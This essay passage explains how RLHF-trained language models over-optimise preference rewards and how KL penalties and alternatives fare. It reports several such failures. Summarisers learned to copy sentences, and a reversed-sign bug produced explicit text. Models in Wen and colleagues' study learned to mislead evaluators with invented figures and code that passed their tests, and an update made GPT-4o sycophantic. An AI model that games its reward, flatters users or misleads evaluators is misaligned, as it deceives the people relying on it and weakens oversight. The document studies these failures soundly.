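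Because the gold score did fall, the team needed a second explanation, and they attributed the fall mainly to unfamiliar text. As the policy moves away from the kind of responses the proxy was trained on, the proxy's score becomes a less reliable measure of quality. For instance, a proxy might learn from normal answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers. Keeping the policy close to the original model reduces this kind of error.

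Early stopping is still valuable, because a policy trained past the peak is worse than one stopped near it. A penalty can hold the policy at a chosen distance from the original model while training continues, but it doesn't show where the peak is, and in ordinary use there is no gold scorer to show it either. A developer has to find a suitable penalty weight by having people judge policies at several distances, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The same judgements would also show when to stop a run without a penalty.

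Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used the defaults. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model, which slows the drift from the original model even when the explicit penalty is zero. The researchers could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

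Çağatan and Akgün's 2025 experiments give some reason to take the warning seriously, because at their lower learning rate the smallest model trained stably without a KL penalty. Small, slow updates may therefore provide some of the restraint that a penalty provides in more aggressive training. But they did not compare gold scores at matched distances from the original model, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the finding about early stopping.

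### Lost skills and pretraining text

A policy can also get worse at tasks that the preference score doesn't measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which was also the source of Gao and colleagues' gold scorer. After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage of text.

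Drift from the original model does not seem to explain the whole problem, because strengthening the KL penalty never fully restored performance on the two tests, even with a coefficient of 2.0, a hundred times the default. Raising the coefficient also lowered the preference score considerably. Replacing the frozen model in the penalty with GPT-3 gave similar results.

Continued training on ordinary text worked better. The team added a term to the objective:

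average of (preference score − β × log-probability gap) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

Here γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. With a suitable γ, the models' performance on SQuAD and DROP recovered, and their preference scores fell very little.

The difference probably arises because the two terms cover different text. A KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses to the training prompts. If those prompts seldom require close reading of a passage, the policy can become worse at it with almost no penalty. The added term covers a broad sample of human writing, so it preserves abilities that the prompts don't exercise. Unlike the word-prediction term in Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss, it works with any ordinary document.

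This result concerns skills rather than over-optimisation of the preference score, but it shows that a penalty that keeps responses close to the original model's on one set of prompts cannot be relied on to preserve the model's behaviour on other prompts.

### A penalty of one thousandth

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used only a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, when they trained chat assistants at Anthropic. They wrote that the penalty probably had a very minor effect during most of training, because the divergence was typically below 100 nats, and that it might be wholly unnecessary.

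With a KL coefficient of 0.001, a drift of 100 nats from the original model lowers the reward by 0.1 points. A 0.1-point lead in preference score corresponds to people choosing one response over another 52.5% of the time, so even a barely noticeable improvement would offset the penalty. With Stiennon and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, the same drift would lower the reward by 5 points.

Anthropic's assistants were usable even though they were trained with almost no explicit KL penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty is not essential to a good gold score. But Anthropic also collected new human comparisons and retrained its preference models as the policies changed. A policy trained for as long against one fixed preference model might well have done worse.

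### When the KL term is built into the loss

By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate preference model. They used direct methods, which adjust the policy on the human comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Its inventors took the formula for π\*, the best policy under a KL penalty, and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

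In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the term with Z is the same for both and cancels. The difference between their rewards is then

β × [log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))]

DPO puts this difference into the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A to B and trains the policy to predict the choices in the data. The policy thus acts as its own preference model. With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the original model to predict the same preference. To predict that 73% of people will choose A, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's must be 10 nats higher than under the original model at β = 0.1, and 20 nats higher at β = 0.05.

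Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct methods over-optimise too, even though they never search for text that a separate scorer overrates. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested DPO and two variants with differently shaped losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

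With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the looser settings, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then deteriorated. The smallest model moved furthest from the original model at any given β and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO over-optimised the least, with little or no over-optimisation in the largest model. DPO and SLiC showed a similar rise and fall with a different model and a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

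Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the general shape of the curve but not that specific formula over the alternative. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the judge was another language model. The decline is more convincing than any single point on the curves because it recurs across methods and settings.

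Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons and so does not determine the probabilities of other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, but no comparisons involving C. The original model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10.

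| Policy's probabilities (A / B / C) | DPO loss per comparison | KL divergence from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 (unchanged) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 2.22 |

Both policies treat A and B equally, so both have the lowest loss possible given the conflicting votes. The second almost always writes C, though the data contain no information about C. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would have sampled C from the policy and penalised the drift from the original model. DPO's loss includes the original model's probabilities but is not computed on the policy's own output, so it does not penalise this drift.

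Real language models can produce far more responses than a dataset can cover. In a small artificial environment where the researchers could track every possible sequence, all three direct methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the training data. This shows how a policy can drift even though its objective was derived from a KL penalty, but it does not prove that the same thing caused the decline in the Reddit summaries.

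The training statistics were little help in detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at predicting the human choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models were better at both. Developers using these methods therefore still have to judge generated text at several points in training to decide when to stop.

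## How can coherent text still game the preference model?

A policy can write good English and still earn its score in ways nobody wanted, such as copying its source, flattering the reader or arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. A coherence constraint does little to stop this, because every sentence is ordinary language.

### Summaries copied from the source

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising models with a KL penalty, and the models wrote grammatical summaries, but mostly by copying. The model trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, although it had no built-in copying mechanism.

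Labellers preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the output of a much simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the source, to the model's summaries for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The model did vary where it copied from. It began its summary with the article's first three words for 77.6% of news articles, but for only 1.4% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit it rarely copied openings such as "hi" or "okay". The team could not attribute this to the preference model, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training.

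Copying also kept the summaries true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model for claims that the source did not support.

| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | How often labellers preferred the copying model (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96% / 91% |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% / 80% |
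| Trained on human-written summaries, then on labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% / 74% |
| Trained on labels only (the copying model) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – |

The two models trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, but they often introduced false statements by swapping names or merging sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down a summary that included information missing from the source, but not one that copied. GPT-2 sometimes copied before the training, and because those summaries were accurate, training made copying more common. On this account, the model did roughly what the team had asked for.

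That does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries, and the preference model learned from their labels to reward it. The team may have added to the effect by cutting each source to 500 tokens. Some human-written summaries may have mentioned facts from the part labellers never saw, and labellers following the instructions would have marked those summaries down.

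The KL penalty was a weak deterrent to copying. The original model copied the first three words of a news article 10.4% of the time. If a policy raised that to 77.6% on a given article, those three words would add about 2 nats to the KL term, which would lower the reward by 0.2 points at the β of 0.1 that the team used for news. Copying the rest of the sentence would probably add little more, because a language model easily predicts text that has already appeared.

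Starting from the model trained on human-written summaries reduced the copying. The final policy then copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but it was much less accurate than the copying model, and labellers liked it less. Whether the copying model failed therefore depends on whether the goal was a summary in new words or just a reliable one.

### A reversed sign

The bug that made one of the same team's models produce sexually explicit text is a different sort of failure. Nothing was wrong with the preference model's ranking, but the training code used it backwards. The intended reward was the preference score minus the KL penalty:

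R = r − β log (π/ρ)

Each term can have the right sign or the wrong one, which gives four combinations.

| Preference score | KL term | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| + r | penalty | Natural text that people would rate highly (the intended reward) |
| + r | bonus | Text that the original model would almost never write |
| − r | bonus | Text that the original model would almost never write |
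| − r | penalty | Natural text that people would rate as badly as possible |

Reversing the sign of the KL penalty, so that it becomes a bonus, leads to gibberish whichever sign the preference score has. The policy then gains the roughly 33 points it would normally lose for a garbled string, which is far more than it could gain or lose through the preference score.

Ziegler and colleagues remark that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if they mean the whole reward, R. Its negative is −r + β log (π/ρ), which turns the KL penalty into a bonus. But their bug also reversed the KL term separately. The two reversals of that term cancelled out, while the preference score was reversed only once:

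−(r + β log (π/ρ)) = −r − β log (π/ρ)

The best policy under this reward gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β). Suppose the original model writes an offensive continuation once in a thousand attempts and a harmless one the rest of the time, and the preference model scores them −3 and +1. At β = 0.5, the intended reward would cut the probability of the offensive continuation to about one in three million, while the reversed reward would raise it to 75%. The text would be as fluent as before.

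The instructions told labellers never to choose sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text, even if it was cheerful, and this determined what "bad" meant here. The policy wrote sexually explicit text no matter how innocent the opening was.

According to the one-paragraph published account, reorganising the code introduced the bug. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only once training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt production, would have let a labeller stop the run.

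Later retellings add detail. In Writer's video script, a researcher introduces the error just before going home. The script suggests that the error was a single deleted minus sign, but acknowledges that OpenAI never published the details. It also describes a loop in which labellers rated the output more and more harshly, which pushed the policy further. This is plausible because the team was collecting labels during some of its runs, but the paper doesn't describe such a loop. The script presents the project as an attempt to give GPT-2 OpenAI's values, but the affected model's task was to continue stories in a positive tone.

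### Stories that ended in weddings

Optimising a model for positive sentiment can also narrow what it writes about without damaging its grammar. The best-known example is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a blog post about language models that settle on a few stock outputs. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a positive-sentiment scorer, and its continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

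Most of the transitions made narrative sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

The evidence for this is thin. janus introduces the anecdote with "something like this" and gives no samples or measurements. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The post was later corrected because janus had wrongly believed that its main subject, the model text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF. The correction does not affect the wedding anecdote, but nobody has confirmed the anecdote with published data.

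We can't count the weddings as a failure of any particular constraint, because janus also doesn't report whether the training included a KL penalty or how strong it was. The behaviour is at least consistent with the published sentiment model's reliance on smiles.

A moderate KL penalty might not have prevented it. Suppose the original model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding. A policy that wrote only those stories, and kept their relative probabilities the same, would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the original model. This is below the published sentiment model's target of 10 nats. The divergence does not depend on the length of the stories, because the policy only selects from stories that the original model could already write.

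Entropy might not reveal the problem either. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023) points out that such a model could have fairly normal entropy at each token even if all its stories ended the same way. The commenter compares this to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory.

The most likely explanation is that a weak sentiment scorer was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If weddings score highest after any opening, the policy earns the most reward by steering every story towards one. janus was more interested in the section break and suggested that it might be an early form of power-seeking, since a fresh start frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. But the reward for weddings would also explain why the policy uses section breaks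 when a story offers no easy route to one, and a single example cannot support a stronger conclusion. janus's prediction that the breaks would become more common with unusual prompts and further optimisation could be tested.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Labellers can spot a copied sentence or a repeated wedding if they look for it. Text that makes labellers worse at judging is harder to guard against. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training produces such text.

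The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate good examples.

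The team then trained the models with PPO against three rewards, two for the reading task and one for programming:

- A specialised preference model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same kind of reading task.
- A general preference model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.
- The programming reward was a simple rule. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

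The programming rule was meant to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with those of human evaluators at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

Finally, people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The team hired 35 experienced readers for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

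| Training reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward, evaluators of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes can't easily explain the increase.

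Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs. Lack of effort does not explain the errors either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

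Both the trained reading model and its untrained version invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about funding open-access journals with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

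The trained model's wrong programs misled people differently, because they could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model also divided its code into fewer functions and used more complicated control flow, so evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on their tests instead. In one pair of wrong programs, only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator tried, but it passed just 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's.

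The reading model's arguments became more coherent, which made its wrong answers harder to detect. This effect is close to the opposite of what a coherence reward measures.

These results are limited because the evaluators worked under time pressure and the models were small by later standards. In programming, the team designed the reward to resemble the evaluators' habits, so it is not very surprising that programs from models trained on it also passed the evaluators' tests. The two learned preference models are stronger evidence, particularly the general one, since neither the website's users nor the training process targeted this reading task. The team did not set out to compare KL penalties, so the study does not show how much a stronger one would have helped.

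### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed a related problem on a much larger scale. It made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

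OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift worse. The company called this an early assessment and said that changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

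An added signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the feedback has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. A fluency reward would make no difference if both answers were equally well written.

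OpenAI released the update because its evaluations and user trials had gone well, and it gave less weight to the doubts of some expert testers. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good.

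The episode shows that a model can write fluently, please its users and do well on its developer's usual measurements while behaving in a way the developer considers harmful. It does not show that a particular constraint failed, because OpenAI does not mention a KL penalty or any other coherence constraint in its account.

### Does a coherence constraint treat only the symptom?

These cases support an argument against relying on coherence constraints. The preference score differs from what people want, and training pushes the model toward text on which the two disagree, including gibberish. A coherence constraint rules out much of the gibberish but leaves the score unchanged, so the model still learns to exploit the disagreements that remain in readable text. The developer also loses an obvious warning sign. Nobody would release a model that answered every question with "easily easily easily",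 but OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Wen and colleagues also point out that developers can usually tell a model is gaming its reward by reading a few outputs, but that this works less well when the outputs mislead the reader.

Their paper also reports results for models trained with true correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method produced better models when the reward was better, which suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused much of the harm.

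A constraint arguably addresses part of the cause by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model's scores are most reliable. This argument is convincing for errors of extrapolation, such as the high scores for strings of adverbs, but it does not cover errors that the preference model learned from its labels. For example, copied sentences were familiar text, and the preference model rewarded them because labellers had rewarded them.

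A second reply is that people can judge readable text. A labeller can't sensibly say which of two garbled strings is the better summary, so the preference model learns almost nothing about summaries from the label. Because their model's output was readable, Ziegler and colleagues could count the copied sentences, check them for accuracy and work out that their labellers might be taking a shortcut. Without a KL penalty, the model would probably have produced gibberish, and they would have learned nothing about the labellers from it. OpenAI likewise identified the problem with GPT-4o within days because people could read its answers and recognise flattery.

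This makes gibberish a poor warning sign, because it shows developers a flaw in the reward but hides any subtler flaws that would have appeared in readable text.

However, the second reply assumes that evaluators can recognise what is wrong with the text. Ziegler's labellers kept judging fresh summaries throughout training, but they favoured copying, so their new labels reinforced it. Wen's evaluators could consult the passage or run the code, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training than before. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not correct such errors. Developers would need to give evaluators more time or better ways to check the answers, which a coherence constraint cannot provide.

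## Can a model stay close to the original and still fail badly, and what helps?

A policy can keep a small KL divergence from the original model and still fail badly. KL divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so it can be small even if the policy occasionally produces a terrible text. It also measures distance from the original model, which imperfectly imitates the people whose writing it learned to predict. Two papers from 2024 prove theorems that formalize these weaknesses. Several remedies look promising, but most of the evidence for each comes from the team that proposed it.

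### What a rare exploit costs

Suppose the original model gives one text a probability of e^−50, about one in 5 × 10²¹, and the preference model scores it 1,000 points above the average. A policy behaves exactly like the original model except that it writes this text 1% of the time. If α is how often the policy writes the text and q is its much smaller original probability, then

KL ≈ α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log(1 − α)

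The first part is 0.01 × (50 − 4.61), or 0.454 nats, and the second is −0.010, so the policy has moved only about 0.44 nats. Its average score has risen by about 10 points, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts only 0.044 points.

The divergence is small because it is averaged over the policy's answers, and few of them contain the improbable text. A target of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment, would allow the policy to write this text in about 21% of answers. At the 1% rate, a developer who read 20 sampled answers would have an 82% chance of missing it, although the jump in average score should make them suspicious.

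### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a policy can gain unlimited reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays small. They write the preference score as U = V + X, where V is the text's true quality and X is the preference model's error. This depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare under the original model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0 as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

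They prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all texts scoring above t to c/t, for a fixed c, while keeping their relative odds unchanged. These texts score more than t and appear c/t of the time, so they add at least c to the average. Raising t makes them rarer in the policy's output without reducing that gain.

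The table applies this construction with c = 10 to a heavy tail, where the original model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and to a light tail, where that probability is e^−t.

| Threshold t | Share of the policy's texts above t | KL with the heavy tail, in nats | KL with the light tail, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

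In both cases the average score rises by at least about 10 points. With the heavy tail, a text that scores ten times higher is only a thousand times rarer. That adds about 7 nats to the KL divergence per such text, but the policy has to produce it only a tenth as often for the same average gain. With the light tail, the divergence per text grows as fast as the score, so the total divergence never falls much.

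If true quality V is light-tailed, it does not rise with the score, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original model must have almost the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited score and no improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem does not show that average quality falls below the original model's.

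The result is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the average quality of the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty would be safe.

Independence is a strong condition, and a preference model can be right on average without meeting it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality follows a bell curve and the scorer makes large errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero, but the highest scores go to answers in that range with large positive errors. Selecting more strictly for high scores therefore can't raise the quality of the chosen answers more than one standard deviation above the average.

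The team also analysed a policy that keeps only texts scoring above some threshold and found the same split between heavy and light tails, so the problem is not confined to KL penalties. In a simulation of best-of-n sampling, they gave the error half the standard deviation of true quality. With bell-curve errors, quality kept rising up to 65,536 samples. With heavier tails, it usually peaked between about 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined.

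### Do real preference models have heavy tails?

The evidence on actual preference models favours the penalty. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two such models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. The Llama texts matter more, because a policy normally starts from a language model rather than random tokens.

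Random samples reveal little about the tail of a distribution, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A developer could gain far more with the same divergence by keeping only the top-scoring 1 in about 630,000 ordinary Llama outputs.

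The team produced the failure by artificially adding a heavy-tailed error to the reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia with PPO, treated a preference model's score as true quality, and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to aim for a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the policy wrote almost nothing but "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion.

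There are good reasons not to expect this in ordinary training. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it, and a policy will almost never sample a text with a probability of e^−50 by chance. The artificial error was easier to exploit because the policy could add "the"s gradually. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite context can't have a heavy-tailed score, because there are finitely many texts and therefore a highest score. Clipping the reward also removes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping would have prevented the collapse in their experiment, but they warn that it can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in trading.

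Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even with ordinary preference models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the preference models' errors depend on answer quality, so that the features a policy exploits also make its answers worse. If so, over-optimisation can happen without heavy tails, so finding light tails is only partly reassuring.

### Close to a predictor of people, but not to people

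Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a model that predicts human text without staying close to what people would do. Developers who keep a policy close to such a model hope to get both.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The predictor is accurate by the usual standard, because the KL divergence from people to predictor is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the predictor has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

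A better predictor would seem to solve this, so Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal one. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. Their proof shows that even this predictor can't rule out behaviour that no human would choose:

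1. Take any hypothesis that fits human behaviour so far.
2. Construct a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. The twin needs a longer program, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions. If this took 20 more bits, the twin would start with about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight.
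4. Data from before the event can't reduce the twin's relative weight, because both hypotheses have predicted the same things.

When the event happens, a policy can start acting as the twin predicts. In this example, that would add at most about 14 nats of KL divergence over the policy's whole lifetime, since a factor of a million is 13.8 nats. The increase comes mostly at the switch, because once the new behaviour has begun, the predictor gives the twin more weight and so assigns a higher probability to that behaviour continuing.

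More training data hardly helps. It helps only by making the simplest event that has never happened more complex to describe, and the paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

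Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. One copy continued a conversation as a student, and a policy trained from the same model played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a suitable weight. Either the policy learned a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then built the policy so that its KL divergence over a whole conversation of 256 tokens could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

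With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy playing the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages too. Much of the policy's divergence from the original model came from the first few empty turns. Later ones added little because the original model, given a run of empty turns, assigned a high probability to more of them. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it shifted only partly towards empty messages. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

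A KL limit of 10 nats allows the policy to adopt a pattern that the original model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy moved further from human behavior than from the original model, which imitates it.

When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The longer conversations spread the budget over more tokens, so a developer who looked only at the divergence per token would have thought them safer.

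The experiment is a weaker test than the theorem might suggest. The ideal predictor is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. In the theorem, the bad behaviour is simple because a short program can describe it as maximising reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Language models also predict repetition easily, which may also explain why silence came to incur little KL penalty. The figure of one in 22,000 is a guess about human conversations. The team also discarded one of its four 10-nat runs because that policy had not learned to earn enough reward.

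Even so, the experiment shows that a policy can change its behavior once, with a modest KL divergence from the original model, and then keep the new behavior with little further divergence. This matters for any system that develops over a long interaction, whether or not it resembles an ideal predictor.

### A penalty that weighs rare texts more heavily

A rare exploit costs so little because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of π(y)/ρ(y). The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

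χ²(π, ρ) = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y) − 1

For the policy that writes the e^−50 text 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about 5 × 10¹⁷, while the KL divergence is 0.44. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 increases the chi-squared divergence from about ten thousand to a million, while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason to prefer it. They start from how people choose a proxy reward. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because, in normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The two rewards have a correlation r on the behaviour of the original policy, though it may break down elsewhere. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the original policy, then

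true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have added to the proxy gain at that divergence. If r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a weaker penalty.

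Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, using a trained classifier to estimate the divergence. In their own comparisons, this gave a higher true reward than the standard penalty on actions alone in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF. They also report that chi-squared divergence was less sensitive to the penalty's weight than KL and often led to a higher true reward.

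The guarantee is hard to use at the distances common in language-model training. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 22,000 for a policy 10 nats from the original model. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the proxy score had risen by about 65 standard deviations. The penalty may still work well in practice, but a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the policy much closer to the original model. A chi-squared penalty would also discourage rare but excellent answers more than a KL penalty does.

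### Lowering the score where preference models disagree

Developers can also trust the score less where it is uncertain. One way to do this is to train several preference models (an ensemble) on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. The models tend to agree on familiar text and may disagree on strange text, so disagreement can be a sign that the score is unreliable.

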